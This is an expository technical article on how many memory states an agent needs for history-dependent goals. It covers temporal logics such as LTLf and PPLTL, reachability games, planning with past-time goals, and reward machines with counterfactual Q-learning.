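The restriction can be more subtle for the goal "at the plant exactly ten steps ago". If the plant is in a corner of the grid, the robot can stay there by driving against the wall, and all 1,024 patterns of visits are possible. If the plant is one cell in from the wall, the robot has to leave after each visit, so it can't be there on two consecutive steps, and only 144 of the patterns are possible. The number still grows exponentially, but each extra step multiplies it by about 1.6 instead of 2.

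Finally, some memory states are impossible in particular cells. For example, the robot can't be in the post cell with the post still uncollected, since entering the cell completes the errand. Each of the five errand cells can therefore occur with only 16 of the 32 subsets, which reduces the 800 combined states in the table to 720.

Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which the current state makes part of the record unnecessary. Two facts, P and Q, can each be true or false, which gives four environment states. The agent earns a reward in any state where Q is true and P was true two steps ago. Recording the value of P one step ago and two steps ago takes two bits, which would give 4 × 4 = 16 combined states. But when Q is false, the agent earns no reward whatever P was two steps ago, so the older bit is unnecessary and 12 combined states are enough. Their algorithm also saves states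 by generating only the combined states that the agent can reach from the initial state.

### Bits and states

A record of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so a small record can describe a very large number of states. If an agent can do 20 errands in any order, recording which ones are done takes only 20 bits, but those bits have 1,048,576 possible values. If the agent moves among 25 cells and has four possible moves, the table for Q-learning would have about 105 million entries. Ordinary Q-learning has to estimate each entry separately, so a record that takes little memory can still make learning very slow. A complete log of 20 moves takes only 40 bits but has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion.

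The method in *HIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016) depends on this distinction. HIRL uses demonstrations to divide a task into k subgoals, which the agent must reach in sequence, and to learn a reward for each part. The agent's state then includes k bits that record which subgoals it has reached. Krishnan and colleagues say that this adds complexity of only O(k), meaning in proportion to k, "instead of exponential in the time horizon".

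That is true of the number of bits. For the number of states, it is true only because the subgoals come in a fixed order. If each bit can switch on only after the one before it, a record of five bits can take just these values:

00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110, 11111

If an agent must reach k subgoals in a fixed order, and one bit records whether it has reached each subgoal, the k bits can take only k + 1 of their 2ᵏ possible values. With five subgoals, that is 6 of 32 values, and with 20 it is 21 of more than a million. If the agent could reach the subgoals in any order, the bits could take all 2ᵏ values.

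One of the paper's tests was simulated parallel parking, in which a car pulls up and then backs in. The two stages can call for different actions at nearly the same position, so it helps to know which stage the car is in. With HIRL's rewards, the car took 32% fewer steps to learn to park with an 80% success rate than it did with rewards from a standard method that ignores subgoals. When the car couldn't sense its own velocity, it still reached that success rate with HIRL's rewards, but not with the standard method's. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the extra memory from the benefit of having rewards along the way.

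### Visiting places within time limits

Time limits seem to greatly increase the number of states required. In one example from *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, an animal gets a food pellet only if it visits locations L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ in order, with a time limit between each location and the next. According to the paper, a Markov state for this task would generally require "exponentially large state spaces", with a variable for whether the animal has visited each location and a buffer to measure each interval.

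Whether this is right depends on what happens when the animal starts again before it has finished. For example, there might be three locations, A, B and C, with four steps allowed from A to B and four more from B to C. The paper's design then needs three yes-or-no variables and two clocks. Each clock has five settings (0, 1, 2, 3 and off), so there are 2³ × 5 × 5 = 200 memory states.

First suppose that each visit to A cancels any attempt in progress and starts a new one, so only one attempt can be live at a time. The agent needs to know only which location comes next and how long ago it reached the last one. It is either idle, waiting for B with the clock at 0 to 3, or waiting for C with the clock at 0 to 3, which makes 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 memory states. In general the number is one plus the sum of the time limits, so it grows in proportion to the number of locations. Ten locations with limits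 of ten steps need 91 memory states, while the paper's design would use about 2.4 trillion.

The clock can stay small because it doesn't matter how long ago a deadline passed. Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *About Time* for timed reward machines, which are reward machines with clocks. They treat all clock values above the largest number in the rules as a single value. In their taxi example, the driver has to pick up a passenger before a clock passes 14, so each clock needs at most 16 values: 0 to 14, and "more than 14". The example's two clocks give up to 256 combinations of values for each state of the reward machine. This works when time comes in whole steps. When a clock can take any real value, it has infinitely many possible values, so Roy and colleagues either divide time into small steps or group the clock values into a finite number of regions.

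Now suppose that overlapping attempts count, so the agent gets the pellet whenever some visit to A, a later visit to B and a later visit to C fall within the limits. In this example, A and B are diagonally next to each other on the grid, and C is adjacent to both. The agent visits A at step 0, B at step 2 and A again at step 4. If it enters C at step 5, the first attempt succeeds, because only three steps have passed since B. If it goes around C instead, reaching B at step 6 and C at step 7, the first attempt is too late but the second succeeds. So at step 4 the agent has to keep track of both attempts.

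The agent needs one clock for the latest visit to A and another for the latest visit to B that came soon enough after a visit to A. Older visits don't matter, because a newer one always leaves more time. Two clocks with five settings each give 25 memory states. The clocks can't both show the same time, since the agent is in only one place at each step. This rules out four states and leaves 21. If the agent can move between the locations quickly enough, all 21 occur, and the Myhill–Nerode test distinguishes every pair.

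With more locations, each completed part of the sequence needs its own clock. For ten locations and limits of ten steps, the nine clocks have at most about 59 million settings in which no two running clocks show the same time. So the paper's claim can hold when attempts overlap, although even then the variables for visited locations are unnecessary. The claim also requires time limits that grow with the number of locations. If every limit stays at ten steps, at most ten clocks can run at once, and the number of settings grows only polynomially with the number of locations.

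The number of states required rises again if the agent gets a separate pellet for every successful attempt. A newer visit to A then no longer replaces an older one, so the agent has to remember which of its recent steps were visits to A, as in the goal about being at the plant ten steps ago.

### Judging success and acting well

All these counts are for a memory that can determine the correct reward after any history. An agent may need fewer states to act well. For five errands in any order, judging the robot takes 32 memory states. The robot could decide in advance to do post, coffee, plant, bin and parcel in that order and remember only which one it is heading for, which takes 5 states. On a grid where every move works as intended, the shortest route also visits the errands in some fixed order, so 5 states are enough for the best possible policy.

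The robot may need more states if it can't fully control where it goes. Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot slides into the bin cell early. The quickest way to finish now depends on which errands are left, and a robot that remembers only its current target might return to the bin unnecessarily. The robot may also need the full record of completed errands while it is still learning which order is best.

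Fijalkow and Horn (2010), in *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games*, worked out how much memory an agent needs in the worst case when it faces an opponent instead of chance. Two players, Eve and Adam, move a token around a graph, and each vertex belongs to the player who chooses the next move from there. Eve wins if the token visits at least one vertex in each of k target sets, in any order. Otherwise, Adam wins. An errand that the robot can do at any of three printers would be a target set with three vertices.

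If every target set has only one vertex, Eve needs at most k memory states, even against an opponent. Consider two targets, s and t. If Eve can force the token from s to t, she can plan to visit s first, and if she can force it from t to s, she can plan to visit t first. If she can do neither, Adam can wait until the token has visited one of them and then keep it from reaching the other. So whenever Eve can win, she can do so by visiting the targets in an order she chooses in advance.

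With larger target sets, Eve can need exponentially many memory states. Fijalkow and Horn show this with a game, retold here with a dispatcher as Adam and a robot as Eve. Each turn, the dispatcher names one of k errands. The robot can do that errand and come back for another, or do every errand except that one and finish for the day. It wins if it has done all k errands. The robot can always win by doing an errand the first time the dispatcher names it and finishing for the day if the dispatcher names it again. It has to remember which errands the dispatcher has already named, which takes 2ᵏ − 1 memory states, one for each set of errands except the full set, because by then the robot has already won.

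To see that five errands really require 31 memory states, suppose a robot has fewer. For each memory state, list the errands that would make it finish for the day if the dispatcher named them. There are 31 sets of errands that leave out at least one of the five, so at least one of these sets, X, matches none of the lists. The dispatcher always names an errand on which X and the robot's current list disagree:

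- If the errand is in X but not on the list, the robot does it and comes back. Every errand it does in this way belongs to X.
- If the errand is on the list but not in X, the robot finishes for the day without doing it. It hasn't done that errand before, so it loses.

If the second case never happens, the robot only ever does errands from X, which isn't all five, so it loses anyway.

Without an opponent or any other uncertainty, the robot can choose one printer for each errand in advance, so it again needs at most k memory states, but that policy may be hard to find. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether Eve can visit every set is NP-complete when she controls all the moves and the sets have three vertices each. For games in which Adam also moves, the paper gives an algorithm whose running time doubles with each target set of more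 than one vertex (an errand with several possible locations) but grows only linearly with the number of single-vertex targets.

Adam needs less memory than Eve. If he can win after the token has visited the first three targets, the same moves also win when it has visited only two of them. He can therefore treat many situations as if the token had visited more targets than it has. Fijalkow and Horn show that he needs at most as many memory states as there are ways to choose half the targets, rounded down, which is 10 for five targets. He needs all 10 in a game where Eve first visits two targets, then Adam visits two, and then Eve visits two more. He can win only by visiting the same two targets Eve chose first, and she has 10 pairs to choose from.

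| Five targets in any order | Memory states |
|---|---|
| Judging who has won | 32 |
| Eve, in the worst case | 31 |
| Adam, in the worst case | 10 |
| Eve, if each target is a single place | 5 |

Finding the exact number can be difficult even for very restricted games. For target sets with at most two vertices, Fijalkow and Horn gave an example in which Adam needs four memory states, and they thought it plausible that he never needs more. *Lower Bounds on Adam's Memory in Generalized Reachability Games with Target Sets* (Neider, November 2026) disproved this with two games, found by computer search, in which Adam needs five and six states. For six target sets of this size, the largest number he can need is between 6 and 20.

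Bouyer and colleagues compare the two kinds of memory in general. An automaton that judges success always gives both players enough memory to play optimally, though sometimes less is enough. Minimising the automaton is easy, but finding the smallest memory for optimal play is much harder. Even with the automaton supplied, it is NP-complete to decide whether a memory of a given size, updated only by the events it reads, is enough on every map.

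## Why can a short description of a goal require so many states?

In temporal logic, a designer can write "do these five errands in any order" with 14 symbols, and the robot needs 32 memory states to carry it out. With 20 errands, the formula has 59 symbols and the robot needs more than a million states. Some formulas require far more states for their length, including one described below that has only 38 symbols and requires more than four billion.

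### Two languages for goals

A formula in temporal logic is built from facts that are true or false at each step. For the grid robot, "post" is true when the robot is in the post cell, "desk" when it is at the desk, and so on. The usual logical symbols combine these facts: ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if … then) and ↔ (exactly when). Temporal operators refer to other steps.

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) has operators that refer to later steps, and a finite sequence satisfies an LTLf formula if the formula is true at the first step. Pure-past linear temporal logic (PPLTL) has operators that refer to earlier steps, and a sequence satisfies a PPLTL formula if the formula is true at the last step.

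| LTLf | Meaning | PPLTL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X a ("next") | There is a next step, and a is true there | Y a ("yesterday") | There is a previous step, and a was true there |
| F a ("eventually") | a is true now or at some later step | O a ("once") | a is true now or was true at some earlier step |
| G a ("always") | a is true now and at every later step | H a ("historically") | a is true now and was true at every earlier step |
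| a U b ("until") | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that | a S b ("since") | b is true now or was true earlier, and a has been true at every step after that |

Because the sequence is finite, it has a last step, where X a is false for every formula a. The formula ¬X true is therefore true only at the last step, so we abbreviate it as "last". Similarly, we abbreviate ¬Y true as "first".

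Here are some of the grid robot's goals in both languages. The order and repetition goals are shortened to three items, and longer versions only need more nesting.

| Goal | LTLf | PPLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Post, then coffee, then plant | F(post ∧ F(coffee ∧ F plant)) | O(plant ∧ O(coffee ∧ O post)) |
| Post, coffee and plant in any order | F post ∧ F coffee ∧ F plant | O post ∧ O coffee ∧ O plant |
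| Water the plant three times | F(plant ∧ X F(plant ∧ X F plant)) | O(plant ∧ Y O(plant ∧ Y O plant)) |
| Knock before entering the meeting room | G ¬meeting ∨ (¬meeting U knock) | H(meeting → O knock) |
| Be delivering coffee that somebody has requested | F(desk ∧ X(¬coffee U (coffee ∧ last))) | coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S desk) |

The watering goal needs the X and Y because without them a single visit to the plant would count as all three. The designer can give the coffee goal a ten-step deadline by adding the condition Y(desk ∨ Y(desk ∨ …)), with ten Ys, which is true if the robot was at the desk within the last ten steps.

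*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* explains that the two languages can express the same goals. Neither can express "visit the plant an even number of times", although that goal needs only two memory states. LDLf, the extension of LTLf that Brafman and colleagues use for rewards, can, because it includes regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns that repeat.

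### From a formula to memory states

Bacchus and colleagues attach rewards to formulas about the past, because a reward should depend on what has already happened. The agent receives the reward at every step where the formula is true. Their algorithm computes what the agent has to remember.

The main operation is regression. Given a formula and the current environment state, regression finds the condition that must have held one step earlier for the formula to be true now. The rules follow from the meanings of the operators:

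- A plain fact needs no history, because the current state shows whether it is true.
- Y a is true now if a was true one step earlier.
- O a is true now if a is true now, or if O a was true one step earlier.
- a S b is true now if b is true now, or if a is true now and a S b was true one step earlier.
- For "not" and "and", apply the rules to each part.

The coffee formula, coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S desk), is false whenever the robot isn't in the coffee cell, whatever happened before. When the robot is there, the formula is true exactly when ¬coffee S desk was true one step earlier. Applying regression again to ¬coffee S desk gives "true" at the desk, "false" in the coffee cell and ¬coffee S desk itself everywhere else. No new conditions appear, so the robot has to remember only the bit for open requests.

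The example with two facts, P and Q, shows the rest of the algorithm most clearly. The reward formula is Q ∧ YYP, and the agent can get from any environment state to any other. The four environment states become 12 combined states.

The algorithm first collects the conditions that may matter. Regressing the reward formula gives YP where Q is true and "false" where Q is false. Regressing YP gives P, which can already be read from the environment state. The agent therefore always has to know whether P was true one step ago, but it has to know whether P was true two steps ago only where Q is true.

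Next, the algorithm attaches labels to the environment states, recording which of these conditions hold. It starts with the labels for an empty history and follows every possible transition, working out each new label from the old label and the two environment states. Here is one history:

| Step | Facts that are true | P one step ago? | P two steps ago? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | No | Not recorded | No |
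| 1 | Q | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Q | No | Yes | Yes |

At step 2, the agent fills in "two steps ago" by copying the "one step ago" entry from step 1. Once the algorithm has followed all the transitions, each of the two environment states without Q has two labels and each of the two with Q has four, for a total of 2 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 12 combined states.

Generating states this way leaves out combinations that can't occur. For the fixed-order goal O(plant ∧ O(coffee ∧ O post)), the algorithm generates only four of the eight combinations of the three O conditions.

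A quicker way to collect the conditions is to take every subformula of the reward formula. In the example, this makes the agent record YYP even where Q is false, so the algorithm generates 16 combined states. A final minimisation step merges those that differ only in this unnecessary detail, which brings the number back to 12. Collecting conditions by regression always gives the fewest combined states, but it can take exponentially many rounds, and the sets of conditions can grow doubly exponentially. Bacchus and colleagues suggest trying regression first and switching to subformulas for any formula that regression handles poorly.

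Subformulas also give an upper limit on the number of labels. Reward formulas with a total length of L have at most L subformulas, each of which is true or false, so there are at most 2ᴸ labels for each environment state. This limit is often far too high. For five errands in any order, L is 14 and the limit is 16,384, but only the five O conditions carry information about the past, which gives 2⁵ = 32 labels. However, the goal "P held n steps ago" needs 2ⁿ memory states, so no algorithm can avoid exponential growth for every formula about the past.

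### A formula that needs a set of patterns

With LTLf, the growth can be doubly exponential. Suppose the office has a panel of n lamps that shows a new pattern at every step, and the robot's goal is to stop on a pattern that the panel has shown before. The following LTLf formula expresses the goal:

F(¬last ∧ (lamp₁ ↔ F(last ∧ lamp₁)) ∧ … ∧ (lampₙ ↔ F(last ∧ lampₙ)))

The formula is true when exactly the same lamps are on at some earlier step as at the last step. It has 3 + 7n symbols and is a slight variation on one in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL* (Artale, Geatti and colleagues, 2025).

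The robot doesn't know which pattern will come next, so it has to remember the whole set of patterns it has seen. If two histories produced different sets, some pattern is in only one of them. If the panel shows that pattern next, stopping there succeeds after one history and fails after the other. By the Myhill–Nerode test, every set needs its own memory state. There are 2ⁿ patterns, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets.

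| Lamps | Symbols in the formula | Possible patterns | Possible sets of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 31 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 38 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |

These are the memory states the robot needs just before it sees the next pattern. An automaton that reads the pattern first and then gives a verdict must also record whether the latest pattern was a repeat, which roughly doubles the number of states.

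The two exponentials correspond to the two steps of the usual translation, which Brafman and colleagues describe. The first step turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, in which one event can lead to any of several states. The automaton accepts a sequence if at least one path through it ends in success. For the lamps, a path can wait, store one pattern, and then check whether the last pattern matches it. With three lamps, 10 states are enough: one for waiting, eight for the stored patterns and one for success. In general, each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the sequence must satisfy, so the number of states is at most exponential in the length of the formula.

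The agent can't know in advance which path will succeed, so the second step tracks all the paths at once. Each memory state is a set of states of the nondeterministic automaton. If that automaton has N states, there can be up to 2ᴺ such sets, and N may already be exponential in the length of the goal's description.

A planner can skip the second step if every action has a single known effect. It can then decide in advance which pattern to store, because it knows which pattern will come back. De Giacomo and colleagues point out that LTLf and PPLTL goals are therefore equally hard in the worst case for this kind of planning. In an MDP, chance affects what happens next, so the planner needs the deterministic version.

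Brafman and colleagues stress that the double exponential is a worst case and that the automata are usually manageable in size. For example, the any-order goal for five errands still needs only 32 memory states when written in LTLf. They also show how to generate memory states one at a time as events arrive, so a program doesn't have to build states it never reaches.

### Why formulas about the past need fewer states

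The number of memory states for a PPLTL formula is at most exponential in the formula's length. Under the regression rules, whether each subformula is true now depends only on the current environment state and on which subformulas were true one step ago. So an agent can store one bit for each subformula and update all the bits at every step. Because the history has already happened, each bit has one value at each step, and the agent has no alternative paths to follow.

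The same method works in reverse for LTLf if we already have the complete sequence. We start at the last step, where every X formula is false, and work backwards, finding the truth of each subformula from its truth one step later. This again takes one bit per subformula. The difficulty with LTLf is that an agent observes the events from first to last.

De Giacomo and colleagues use this reversal to build a deterministic automaton for a PPLTL formula. They replace each past operator with its future counterpart, so Y becomes X and S becomes U. The new formula is true of a sequence exactly when the PPLTL formula is true of that sequence in reverse. To evaluate the new formula from the end of the reversed sequence is to read the original sequence from the beginning, as an agent does.

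This difference also affects planning. For an MDP with rewards that depend on history, the worst-case planning time is doubly exponential in the length of an LTLf reward formula but only singly exponential in the length of a PPLTL one.

### Should designers always write about the past?

Writing a goal in PPLTL instead of LTLf doesn't reduce the number of memory states it requires, because that number depends on the goal and not on the formula. With n lamps, the goal of stopping on a repeated pattern needs 2^(2ⁿ) memory states in any language. A PPLTL formula of length L provides at most 2ᴸ, so L has to be at least 2ⁿ. For 20 lamps, the LTLf formula has 143 symbols, while any PPLTL formula for the same goal needs more than a million.

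Artale and colleagues proved that each language can be exponentially shorter than the other. For the opposite case, suppose the robot has to stay until the pattern that the panel showed at the first step comes back. In PPLTL, this is

O(¬first ∧ (lamp₁ ↔ O(first ∧ lamp₁)) ∧ … ∧ (lampₙ ↔ O(first ∧ lampₙ)))

The robot only has to remember the first pattern and whether it has come back. This takes 2ⁿ + 2 memory states, or 10 for three lamps. Yet any LTLf formula for this goal must be exponentially long.

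Suppose that a short LTLf formula, a, were true exactly when the pattern at the first step appeared again later. Then F a would be true exactly when some pattern appeared twice, because F allows any step to serve as the first. ¬F a would be true exactly when no pattern appeared twice, and it would be only two symbols longer than a.

Consider a sequence that shows half of the possible patterns, once each, and then the other half. It contains no repeats, so an automaton for ¬F a must accept it. Suppose the accepting paths for two such sequences, which begin with different halves A and B, passed through the same state at the midpoint. The automaton would then also accept A followed by the patterns missing from B. But some of those patterns are in A, so this sequence would contain a repeat. The automaton therefore needs a different state for each possible half, even if it is nondeterministic.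 There are 12,870 ways to choose half of 16 patterns and 601,080,390 ways to choose half of 32, and the number grows doubly exponentially with n. Since an LTLf formula has a nondeterministic automaton whose number of states is at most exponential in the formula's length, the length of a must be exponential in n.

Artale and colleagues' published proof applies the automaton step to "some pattern appears twice" instead of its negation. The step fails there because a nondeterministic automaton needs only about 2ⁿ states to store one pattern and check whether it appears again. Applying the step to the negation repairs the proof, so the theorem holds.

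A designer still has to choose which language to write a goal in, because automatic translation can make the formula much longer. The best method that De Giacomo and colleagues know of can produce a formula that is triply exponential in the length of the original. The lamp examples show that any translation must sometimes cause at least exponential growth, and nobody knows where between these two bounds the true worst case lies. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore recommend PPLTL only for goals that are naturally short when written in it. One of their examples is "every time you took the bus, you bought a new ticket beforehand", or H(bus → Y(¬bus S ticket)), which takes a noticeably longer formula in LTLf.

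The lamp goals are extreme cases, designed so that one language needs a much longer formula than the other. For the robot's errands, the formulas have similar lengths in both languages, so the choice of language matters much less.

### Storing the memory as variables

At the end of their 1996 paper, Bacchus and colleagues suggested adding variables to the description of the environment instead of listing the combined states. De Giacomo, Favorito and Fuggitti (2022) used a similar idea to build an automated planning tool in *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic*.

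A planner receives a list of facts, an initial state, a set of actions with their effects, and a goal, then searches for actions that lead to the goal. Ordinary planners accept only goals that depend on the final state. The 2022 method rewrites a problem with a PPLTL goal as an ordinary planning problem by adding at most one yes-or-no variable for each "yesterday" or "since" subformula. "Once" and "historically" count as "since" because they are shorthand for it. Each variable records whether some condition was true one step earlier, and every action updates all the variables by the same rules.

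The coffee formula, coffee ∧ Y(¬coffee S desk), needs just one variable, v, for whether ¬coffee S desk was true one step ago. After each step, the update is

new v = desk ∨ (¬coffee ∧ v)

where "desk" and "coffee" refer to the cell that the robot is about to leave. The goal is now an ordinary one, coffee ∧ v.

| Step | Cell | v | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Desk | 0 | No |
| 1 | Empty cell | 1 | No |
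| 2 | Coffee | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | Empty cell | 0 | No |
| 4 | Coffee | 0 | No |

The variable v is the bit for open requests, delayed by one step. The goal of doing 20 errands in any order needs 20 variables, and "at the plant exactly ten steps ago" needs ten. The rewritten problem is polynomial in the size of the original, and the rewriting never lists the memory states.

De Giacomo and colleagues tested their tool, Plan4Past, with two existing planners, one for actions with known effects and one for actions with uncertain effects. They first gave it ordinary goals to measure how much time the extra variables added. On 102 problems about stacking blocks and 150 about operating a lift, the planner took almost the same time with the rewritten problems as with the originals.

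They then compared Plan4Past with two tools that build an automaton for the goal. In one test, a lift had to serve between 3 and 20 passengers in any order, so the automaton grew exponentially with the number of passengers. Both tools reached the five-minute time limit with far fewer passengers than Plan4Past did. Results were less clear-cut when actions had uncertain effects. Plan4Past was competitive with one of the tools, and sometimes better, on block-stacking problems, but all three solved few instances of a problem about driving with a risk of flat tyres.

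The method avoids building the automaton, but the combined states still exist. With 20 passengers, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of people the lift has served, and in the worst case the planner may have to search through a large share of them. A good planner can often avoid this by estimating the distance to the goal to decide where to search. In the worst case, planning for PPLTL goals is as hard as planning for ordinary goals. Both problems are PSPACE-complete when actions have known effects and EXPTIME-complete when they don't, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in either case.

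The shorter description doesn't help ordinary Q-learning, which still needs its full table. Variables also help little if the goal requires too many of them. To stop on a repeated pattern, the robot needs one bit for each pattern it might have seen, which is 8 bits for three lamps but more than a million for 20.

### Goals without an end

LTLf and PPLTL describe finite sequences, but some goals have no final step. For example, an office robot may have to keep answering requests for as long as it runs. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) extended both languages to infinite sequences by adding four ways to apply a finite formula to the history so far.

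| Form | The history so far satisfies a … | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| ∀ a | after every step | It has never entered the meeting room before knocking |
| ∃ a | after at least one step | It has done all five errands |
| ∀∃ a | after infinitely many steps | No coffee request is open |
| ∃∀ a | after every step from some point on | It has watered the plant within the last ten steps |

The third example means that the robot eventually answers every request, because a request it never answered would stay open forever. Designers can combine these forms with "and", "or" and "not". Both extended languages can express everything that standard linear temporal logic can express about infinite sequences.

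*Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (De Giacomo, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the languages to MDPs, where the aim is to maximise the probability of achieving the goal. The method builds a deterministic automaton for each finite formula, shrinks it, adapts it to infinite sequences, and combines the results into one automaton. It then pairs that automaton's states with the MDP's states, as in the 1996 construction.

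For the form ∃∀ a, no finite history shows that a will stay true forever, so the automaton has two copies of its states, and an extra action lets the agent move once from the first to the second. In the second copy, the attempt fails if a is ever false. The agent loses nothing by waiting to make this move, because an MDP with finitely many states eventually settles, with probability 1, into a group of states that it never leaves, and by then the agent can tell whether a will stay true.

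The combined automaton can still have doubly exponentially many states for an LTLf+ formula, which is built from formulas about the future, but at most singly exponentially many for a PPLTL+ formula, which is built from formulas about the past. De Giacomo and colleagues note that no method can improve on either limit in the worst case. For PPLTL+, a program can again store the automaton as variables, so the automaton's description stays polynomial in the length of the formula. The 2025 paper has no experiments and leaves the implementation to future work.

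## How does a reward machine track progress, and which goals are beyond it?

Translating a temporal formula produces an automaton that checks whether an agent has succeeded. A reward machine is a similar automaton that also outputs rewards, and the agent can inspect its rules. Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano and Sheila McIlraith proposed reward machines in 2018 and gave a fuller account in *Reward Machines*. They pointed out that a person usually has to program the reward function anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent.

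A reward machine consists of

- a finite set U of machine states, one of which is the start state u₀
- a set F of terminal states, where the task ends
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and the events σ occur
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for that step.

A labelling function L(s, a, s′) connects the machine to the environment by listing the events that occur when action a takes the agent from s to s′.

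The standard example is an office grid with a coffee machine, an office and some fragile decorations. The agent has to fetch coffee and deliver it to the office without stepping on a decoration. The reward machine for this task has two non-terminal states.

| Machine state | Events | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without coffee | Coffee, no decoration | With coffee | 0 |
| Without coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
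| Without coffee | Anything else | Without coffee | 0 |
| With coffee | Office, no decoration | End | 1 |
| With coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| With coffee | Anything else | With coffee | 0 |

Here is one run, in which the agent happens to enter the office before it has any coffee.

| Step | Agent enters | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Office | Office | Without coffee | 0 |
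| 2 | Empty cell | None | Without coffee | 0 |
| 3 | Coffee machine | Coffee | With coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Empty cell | None | With coffee | 0 |
| 5 | Office | Office | End | 1 |

The machine state is a memory state, so pairing it with the agent's cell gives an ordinary MDP over combined states (s, u):

P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

R((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

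Toro Icarte and colleagues call this version a simple reward machine. In their general version, each machine state outputs a reward function of s, a and s′ instead of a number. This helps when part of the reward depends on physical details, such as how much force a robot applies to its joints. A general machine needs only one state to express any Markov reward, because that state can output the reward function. A simple machine depends more on its labels. Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that it can't reward the agent for reaching a particular cell unless the labelling function has an event for that cell.

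Designers can write a reward machine directly or compile one from another language. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that LTLf and regular expressions can. They can therefore express goals that LTLf can't, such as visiting the plant an even number of times.

### Using one real step many times

The simplest way to learn with a reward machine is to run Q-learning on the combined states. When the agent enters the office without coffee, it updates one entry in its table and learns only that this move earned no reward.

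But the agent also knows the machine's rules, so it can work out that the same move would have earned 1 if it had been carrying coffee. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps a separate table Q_u for each machine state u. After each real step, it updates all of them:

Q_u(s, a) ← Q_u(s, a) + α [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ max Q_u′(s′, a′) − Q_u(s, a)]

Here σ is the set of events that occurred, and u′ = δᵤ(u, σ) is the machine state that would have followed from u. If u′ is terminal, the term with the maximum is 0.

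Suppose all entries start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. When the agent enters the office without coffee, the entry for that move stays at 0 in the "without coffee" table but rises to 0.5 in the "with coffee" table. If the agent later moves into the cell just before the office, the "with coffee" entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The agent is learning the way to the office before it has found any coffee.

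*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) explains that these counterfactual updates are valid because the machine state doesn't affect how the agent moves, which is also why QR-Max can learn the effect of each move just once. If a full cup made the robot slower, this would no longer hold, and the designer would have to include the cup in the environment state.

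A later version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), generates the same imagined steps but can pass them to any algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. When values are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates, and both keep Q-learning's guarantee of reaching an optimal policy. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM can use a single network that receives the machine state as an input.

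Both methods fill the table with fewer real steps, but the table stays the same size and every step requires one update per machine state. This becomes a problem when there are many memory states to imagine. In Roy and colleagues' timed reward machines, for example, there are many possible clock readings, so the agent imagines only those close to the real one, typically within five steps.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also proposed a hierarchical method that learns a separate policy for each transition between machine states, such as "get the coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each lower-level policy is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible, which can make the whole task slower. For instance, the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another is closer to the office.

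### The original experiments

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods with ordinary learning on the combined states. In the office grid, the agent learned four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol four locations. Across 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and was far ahead of ordinary Q-learning. The hierarchical method was faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. CRM's lead was smaller when the agent learned only one task and so had fewer chances to reuse its experience. The lead was much larger in a Minecraft-like grid with ten crafting tasks, where rewards were rarer.

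The researchers also used a simulated robot with six joints, which had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the robot averaged nine laps with CRM and about six with the hierarchical method. With CRM, it learned to slow down before each turning point, while with the hierarchical method it ran at full speed and overshot. The standard algorithm without counterfactual updates was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

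Counterfactual updates helped less in a second task with the same robot. The robot had to run past a series of markers and received its only large reward at the last one. Imagining that it had already passed the earlier markers didn't help it find this reward, because it still had to reach the last marker. The hierarchical method, which also rewards the agent for each marker, finished in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

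CRM's extra updates also take computing time. Learning a single office task took 2.5 seconds on average with ordinary Q-learning and 11.9 seconds with CRM. The gap was wider for the ten Minecraft-like tasks, which took 1.3 minutes with Q-learning and 49.2 minutes with CRM, because CRM updated the machine states of all ten tasks after every step.

### What has built on reward machines

Much of the later work deals with the labelling function. The original method assumes that somebody has written one and that it detects every event correctly. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses unreliable labels. Krug and Neider instead remove the labelling function. In their symbolic reward machines, each transition has a condition on the raw environment state, such as "x is between 3 and 5". In their tests, these methods performed as well as existing reward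 machine methods.

Labels can also replace some of the machine's memory. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), the labelling function takes the whole experience so far as input instead of only the latest step. These labels can depend on past events that the machine state doesn't record, so counting machine states may underestimate how much the agent has to remember.

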